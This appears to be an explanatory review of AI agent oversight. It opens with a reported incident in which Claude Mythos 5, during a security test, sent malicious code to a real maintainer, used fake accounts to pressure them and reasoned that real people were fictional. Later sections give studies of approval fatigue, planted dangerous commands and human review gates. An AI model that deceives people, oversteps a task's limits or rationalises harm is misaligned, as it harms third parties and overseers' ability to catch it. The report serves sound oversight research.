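In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

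In the worst run, the model tried to reach its target through software that an unrelated person maintained. It submitted malicious code to that person's project and created fake accounts to press them to get the code approved, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes. It also tried to mislead other AI coding assistants. The code was never accepted, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

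No one approved the model's individual steps, but AISI acknowledged that its choices in setting up the test had partly enabled the behaviour. Without an open connection, the model could still have written the same malicious code but could not have sent it anywhere.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had good grounds to think so, the incident would be a misunderstanding about the limits of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run with different information.

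### What the replays changed

The model had been working from a summary of its earlier steps, much like the memory files in the AI Village. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs from each version, they let the model continue its task, with a program inventing the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. In others, they instead asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

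The clarifications changed its answers. After about four, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. They did not change its conduct. With all 16 in place, it still went on with the attack in every one of 25 runs. (The count includes runs where it only attempted or prepared a harmful step.)

A direct prohibition worked much better: when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is still high for an explicit prohibition. The comparison suggests that Mythos 5 gave much less weight to facts about who would suffer than to an order to stop, even though it could draw the right conclusion from those facts when asked.

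One explanation is that the question directs the model's attention to possible harm, which it may never consider while working on a technical problem. This is partly right. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also used poor reasoning to reach the convenient answer. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often said no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

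Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task. The one-sidedness is good evidence of a bias, though a little weaker because the maintainer was real, and a careless argument for the correct conclusion would be easier to overlook. Their evidence about training is indirect, because AISI doesn't have the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

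When the researchers asked about the maintainer after every step of a run, Mythos 5 became more likely over time to say that the person was simulated, although the evidence had not changed. The false belief seems to have grown as the model continued the task that the belief excused, much as the Village agents' claims about their website grew with each email. It might help to ask a fresh copy of the model the same question before any risky step, and to use its answer to decide whether to go ahead. That would not have been enough in the original incident, because the model lacked most of the clarifications and would often have given the wrong answer.

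The behaviour can still cause harm when it rests on a mistaken belief. A model that can convince itself that a real person is fictional could do so outside a test as well, and OpenAI has reported that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. The mistaken belief also makes the behaviour harder to detect. In a separate incident at Anthropic, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning made them look acceptable.

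### How widely models differ

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in replays of the incident, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers instead asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

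Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios around similar cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it did not try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
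| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models alone ranged from 0% to 60%, so an agent's developer is a poor predictor of its behaviour. Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never attempted delivery. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's was mostly that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt delivery if it were more capable or the target were easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs its output correctly described the tool responses as made up.

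The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better training.

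## How do people supervise agents, and do they notice mistakes?

A person supervising an agent may still be able to stop it when it goes ahead with something harmful. But people often miss mistakes that researchers have planted, and they usually feel confident in the work anyway. As they gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer steps individually and interrupt it more often. They catch more mistakes when a prompt shows an action's consequences, and they push back on plans far more often than on individual commands.

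### Approving less and interrupting more

The most complete data on everyday supervision comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow its users' sessions from start to finish. The company's February 2026 usage study measured how long turns last. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months.

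The longest turns did get longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had gone back from holiday hobby projects to routine work.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

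People who trust an agent more also stop it more, because they rely less on approval prompts to catch its mistakes. If the choir secretary has to approve every email, she can reject one with a wrong recipient and has little need to interrupt the agent. If she has turned the prompts off, she has to stop the run instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

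That is a reasonable reading, but experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

People sometimes interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, people stopped Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

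### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for a password or other access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%).

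Some of these stops are unavoidable, since an agent cannot log in without a password. Others happen because Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. The company considers this a useful safety property, though it admits Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

People who rely on an agent's questions can miss mistakes, because an agent must have some doubt before it asks. The agents in the AI Village spent days looking for a nonexistent list of 93 people, and Claude Mythos 5 treated a real software maintainer as fictional. In both cases, a person who waited for the agent to raise the problem would have found out too late.

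### What the usage data cannot show

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic can see only individual tool calls. It sampled nearly a million and had Claude classify each one. About 80% seemed to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

The 73% is best read as an upper limit. Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. For example, a transcript may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it.

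People also seemed to be less involved in harder work. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, but mistakes are likely to be hardest to see in complex tasks.

The data come from one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result by running it. Supervision may look different in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. More importantly, usage records include approvals and interruptions but not the mistakes that nobody noticed, which can only be counted by someone who knows where the mistakes are.

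### The gap between permitted and possible autonomy

Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest turns also grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks or product improvements contributed, as well as the models' abilities.

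METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of turns ended within about 42 minutes. These figures are hard to compare because, as Anthropic cautions, METR's measures a person's working time and its own measures the model's running time. A model might take 40 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours.

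A 50% success rate is also a good reason to keep checking on an agent when failure would have serious consequences. People could let agents run for longer than they do, but whether they should depends partly on how likely they are to notice mistakes.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval.

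The 97% acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because if nearly all the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them too. Comparing it with the acceptance rate for plans is more informative, although the two aren't equivalent. Users get a plan in ordinary language before the work begins, and they may reject it simply because they prefer another approach. Some 62% of users had also reduced the prompts they saw at some point, by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

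An experiment tested attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of approval prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

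About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why five in six testers approved the command early in a session.

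Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. So a person who reviews prompts the way these testers did adds almost no protection beyond the check, and is least helpful when the check has failed.

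The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a mistake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the results can't show whether any particular person is consistently careful. The vendor ran the sessions and recorded the results for a company with an interest in replacing the prompts. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or the check would have stopped.

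Data from real sessions give the result some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that the check still let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of its safety. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This would help only if they read much more carefully than the testers did.

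### What a prompt lets people see

Some people approve harmful actions because the approval prompt gives them no way to recognise the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

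An action that is harmless in itself can also become harmful because of an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it. The permission request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

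To find out what would help, researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
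| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the volunteers' approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

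The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. Few people would spend that long on prompts every day, so a detailed prompt is practical only if the agent rarely asks.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The studies differ in many ways, but the difference in tasks probably matters a great deal. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were bad, while the testers were trying to get through a coding task and met one bad command among many ordinary ones. Real supervision is more like the testers' situation, so the rates in the table are probably too optimistic, even if the ranking of the prompts holds.

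### Checking finished work

People who skip the individual steps can still inspect the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it failed the supplied checks and came with a comment that revealed the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks despite a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

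The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Supervisors' stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. Time spent was a better guide, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

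In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so laziness was not the main problem. But the extra check was often the wrong one. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. The participant had to test a charge with an equal refund and see that the total was not zero.

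In 40 cases, participants tested a risk that was specific to the task, and in 35 they produced output that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they looked at the output and didn't realise what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects by other routes.)

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so understanding the work may help a supervisor more than understanding how agents behave.

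A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

People who miss errors may also misjudge how often agents fail. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who thought a type of failure was plausible but said they had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than did those who had experienced it. Some of those who reported never experiencing the failure may have done so without noticing.

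People also miss agents' mistakes in tasks other than coding. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

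In the second study, participants reviewed finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

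The third study compared a new display, built around that list, with the agent's ordinary log. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, at 77% (37 correct judgements out of 48) compared with 73% (35 out of 48). People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the log. But people using the new display were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks contributed, since a mark could appear beside a requirement that the agent had only claimed to meet.

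### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures will get worse, because supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, its operator is left with the rare cases it can't handle. But doing the routine work kept the operator in practice and aware of what the system was doing, so the operator becomes less prepared for failures as the machine improves.

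Mitchell and colleagues argue that a good supervisor of agents needs to pay attention, follow what the agent is doing and understand the task. In their account, agents produce material faster than anyone can read it, and most of it is fine, so people fall back on mental shortcuts. They become prone to automation bias, which means accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also get less practice at the task because the agent does it, and newcomers may never learn it.

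Finally, if developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents whose work is easy to approve over agents whose work is right. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

The argument combines two kinds of decline, lapsing attention and loss of skill, and the evidence for the first is better. The testers' falling refusal rate suggests that attention does lapse, though it might recover after a break. Losing a skill would be more serious, but for that Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on users' own accounts and on research into other uses of automation and AI, such as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty". None of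 the experiments on agents described here followed the same supervisors for months, which would be necessary to measure such a loss.

However, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They checked no more often than before, but they were better at recognising a defect when their checks exposed it. So people can get better at supervising by doing it, at least over a short session with quick feedback. Ordinary work rarely gives such quick feedback, because a missed mistake may come to light weeks later or never.

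This makes one of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies look especially promising. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them, and treating a miss as a sign that the supervisor needs rest or retraining. They also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, rotate between duties, and sometimes write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. However, practising without AI uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save, and they acknowledge that measuring supervisors' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

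Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is different from adapting to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions while they are still trying to follow it. The usage data show that people are adapting to agents by approving less and interrupting more, but we don't yet know whether they catch more mistakes that way.

### Supervising plans and exceptions

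Another reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people don't have to watch every step. They could agree a plan with the agent, let it work, and deal only with the exceptions. They would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners said they paid closer attention when the work was important or risky.

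Some experimental evidence supports planning. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, people who had used a plan were not clearly better at correcting it.

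Rules set in advance did worse in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this test, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

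The people who approved every action blocked 60% of unrequested actions, compared with 54% for the group helped by a model and 40% for those who had written rules. The difference between the approval and rules groups remained after statistical adjustment, but the groups were not perfectly comparable because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then tended to say yes when asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 people asked in the rules group agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that was asked to approve every action.

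Part of that difference arose because people who strongly objected to such access could choose "never" and so didn't see the prompt. This can't explain the overall result, because the 40% already includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's experiment doesn't test this. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including the time spent writing the rules, was not reliably shorter.

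A firm rule about one consequential step may work better than a general preference for being asked. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, describes a user whose single condition on outgoing messages was that "nothing sends without a human". Another user kept getting requests to approve steps they had already authorised, and took this as a sign of a faulty set-up. These individual accounts don't show which user was safer, but they suggest that people value approval requests more when they still have a decision to make.

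Supervising by plan can also fail because the agent may not do what the plan says. The research institute Data & Society (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", where failures can arise both when an agent turns a goal into a plan and when it carries the plan out. The invoice agent's plan could have been good, since the error came only when it put the wrong rows in the file. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers nevertheless tend to trust an agent to follow its plan.

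Supervising by exception brings back Bainbridge's problem, because the person will see only unusual cases, after a long stretch with nothing to do. Someone or something also has to identify those cases, but an agent can flag only what it has doubts about, and an automated check can flag only what it recognises. In Anthropic's test, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, which nobody would have seen in a system that showed people only the exceptions.

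The choir secretary would do best to focus on the plan and the few steps she can't undo. She should approve the final email, but she doesn't need to approve each page the agent opens. The approval prompt would need to show the actual message and the full recipient list, because "Send the concert announcement?" would look the same whether the agent had selected the choir's members or everyone in the address book.

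## Does a person in the loop improve the result?

A person usually improves an agent's work when the agent is often wrong and the person knows something the model doesn't. When the agent is nearly always right, the same person can make the result worse by blocking or changing good work. For most tasks, nobody knows whether a person does more good than harm. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, most benchmarks test agents alone, and few studies test an agent both with and without a person on the same tasks.

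### Three different comparisons

The question of whether AI works better with a person can mean three different things. One is how an agent working alone compares with a person working alone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. This shows how often an agent could replace the freelancer, but not how well the two would do together.

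A study can compare an agent alone with the same agent plus a person, which shows whether the person adds anything. It can also compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. An employer deciding who should do a job needs this second comparison, because there is little point in pairing a person with an agent if either would do better alone.

A pair can beat the person and still lose to the agent. Suppose the agent gets a fraction a of its answers right. A person reviews them, leaving a right answer alone with probability k and correcting a wrong one with probability r. The pair's accuracy is then

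a·k + (1 − a)·r

In a hypothetical case, an agent is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. When the person reviews the agent's answers, they keep 90% of the right ones (k = 0.9) and correct 30% of the wrong ones (r = 0.3). The pair is then right 84% of the time, 14 points better than the person alone but 6 points worse than the agent alone. A study without an agent-only group would show the improvement over the person but not that the review lowered the agent's accuracy.

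The pair beats the agent only if

r / (1 − k) > a / (1 − a)

If the agent is right half the time, a reviewer improves the result as long as they correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. At 90% accuracy, the rate of correction has to be more than nine times the rate of spoiling, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times. So as the agent improves, a useful reviewer can become a hindrance without getting any worse at the job. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and the reviewer may still be worth having if a wrong answer does far more damage than a needless rejection.

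Older experiments fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 106 experiments and found that human-AI pairs did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pairs tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the review as showing that teams do worse than either partner alone, which is too negative.) The experiments predate today's agents, so the averages are mainly of historical interest.

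### A research pipeline with and without people

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a more direct test on agents. They had a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents carry out whole social-science projects, from choosing a question to drafting the paper, using four large datasets on health and population.

In the autonomous version, the program moved from one stage to the next by itself, and the model wrote its own code to prepare the data and run the statistics. The other version paused at three gates, where a person had to approve the research question, the argument that the data could show cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

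Each version ran 100 times. Three expert reviewers then looked for critical flaws, such as a question the data could not answer or a reference that did not exist. They judged that 72 of the autonomous runs failed, compared with 16 of the gated runs.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the gates were not the only difference. The gated version also used fixed code for the data and statistics, instead of code that the model wrote. To separate the two changes, they ran another 80 projects on two of the datasets, with 20 in each combination:

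| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Model-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The gates lowered the failure rate by 15 percentage points when the code was fixed and by 25 when the model wrote it. Replacing model-written code with fixed code lowered it more, by 25 points with gates and 35 without. Together, the two changes lowered it by 50 points. The gates account for 50% of that reduction if we count them first and 30% if we count the fixed code first.

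If we combine the two rows, 13 of the 40 runs with gates failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without them. With so few runs, the gates' true effect could be anywhere from roughly nothing to a cut of about 40 percentage points in the failure rate. Zhu and colleagues also tentatively suggest that gates and fixed code strengthen each other. In percentage points, their figures lean the other way, because the gates prevented more failures when the model wrote the code, but the difference is only two runs.

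The definition of failure also favours the gates. If the person refused to publish a flawed study, the run counted as a success because the flaw went no further. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but the run still produced no usable paper. The reviewers judged the causal argument credible in 65% of the gated runs and 31% of the autonomous ones. Only 16 gated runs counted as failures, so at least 19 of the 35 without a credible argument did not, presumably because the person had stopped the study. For someone who wants more good papers rather than fewer bad ones, the 65% is more relevant than the 16% failure rate.

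The reviewers were not supposed to know which version had produced a study, but a record ending with a person's refusal would have revealed it.

One of those refusals shows what the person contributed. The agents proposed to estimate how a health insurance scheme in rural China affected inflammation, using a comparison of rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This method works only if the two groups were changing in similar ways beforehand, and a fixed statistical test showed that they weren't. The model understated the problem in its early drafts. Later rounds of automated review treated it as serious, and the person then refused to publish.

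In this case the fixed test found the flaw, and the person had the power to stop the paper. A second model with the same power might have stopped it too, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this. Their results are therefore better evidence for having an approval step than for having a human in charge of it.

The autonomous version did worst on the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of its runs failed, compared with 16% of the gated runs. The gap was smallest for a survey of older Chinese adults, where 64% of the autonomous runs and 20% of the gated runs failed. PubMed, a database of medical research, returned two results for the register and 5,175 for the survey, so the model's training data probably contained much less about the register. Each rate comes from only 25 runs, but they suggest that a person helps most with data that the model's training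 covered least.

### When a gate isn't worth having

Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for how much attention a gate deserves. A researcher has a fixed amount of attention for each stage of the work, spends a share λ of it at a gate, and spends the rest on general oversight. The best share is

λ* = (1 / ψ_A) · ln(χ n ψ_A / ψ_Z)

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates for that stage, and χ measures how tightly their quality clusters. The terms ψ_A and ψ_Z describe how productive the researcher's attention is at the gate and in general oversight.

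If χnψ_A is no larger than ψ_Z, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so the researcher should not use a gate. For instance, if χ is 1.5, ψ_A is 3 and ψ_Z is 6, a stage with one candidate needs no gate. In a stage with ten candidates, the researcher should spend about two-thirds of their attention at the gate.

The paper calls the zero case full automation, but the researcher still spends all their attention on general oversight. The formula also doesn't count that attention as an expense, so it can help someone decide where to look but not whether looking is worth their time. The experiment doesn't settle this either, because Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at the gates. A run cost at most $1.50 in API fees, so the person's time was probably the larger expense.

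### Earlier trials and simulated people

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite three earlier studies, of CowPilot, Magentic-UI and Collaborative Gym, that also found better results with a user than without one. CowPilot and Magentic-UI are systems that let a user take over the browser from an agent. Collaborative Gym is a test in which a user and an agent work on a task together.

Some of the users in these studies were simulated by language models. Collaborative Gym found gains with both simulated and real users, while Magentic-UI's performance comparison used simulated ones. A simulated user doesn't get bored, and if the experimenters give it information that the agent lacks, any improvement may come mainly from that information. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that simulated users often fail to reflect how much real people vary, which makes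 such comparisons less valid.

Real users had trouble making themselves understood in Collaborative Gym, where communication errors occurred in 65% of cases with a real user. Users also changed their minds. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' own study of Magentic-UI, participants often revised their idea of a correct result while the agent was working. This is awkward for an experimenter who needs a fixed right answer, but it is one of the best reasons to keep the user involved, because even a perfect agent can't follow a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

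### What agents can now do alone

Agents need less and less help on well-defined software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by METR, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

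An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who could recognise in advance the tasks the agent always fails would help more by taking those over than by watching it attempt everything.

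The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

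The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically, and the people whose completion times set the scale were new to each task. Some of METR's newer tests depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Still, the best newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

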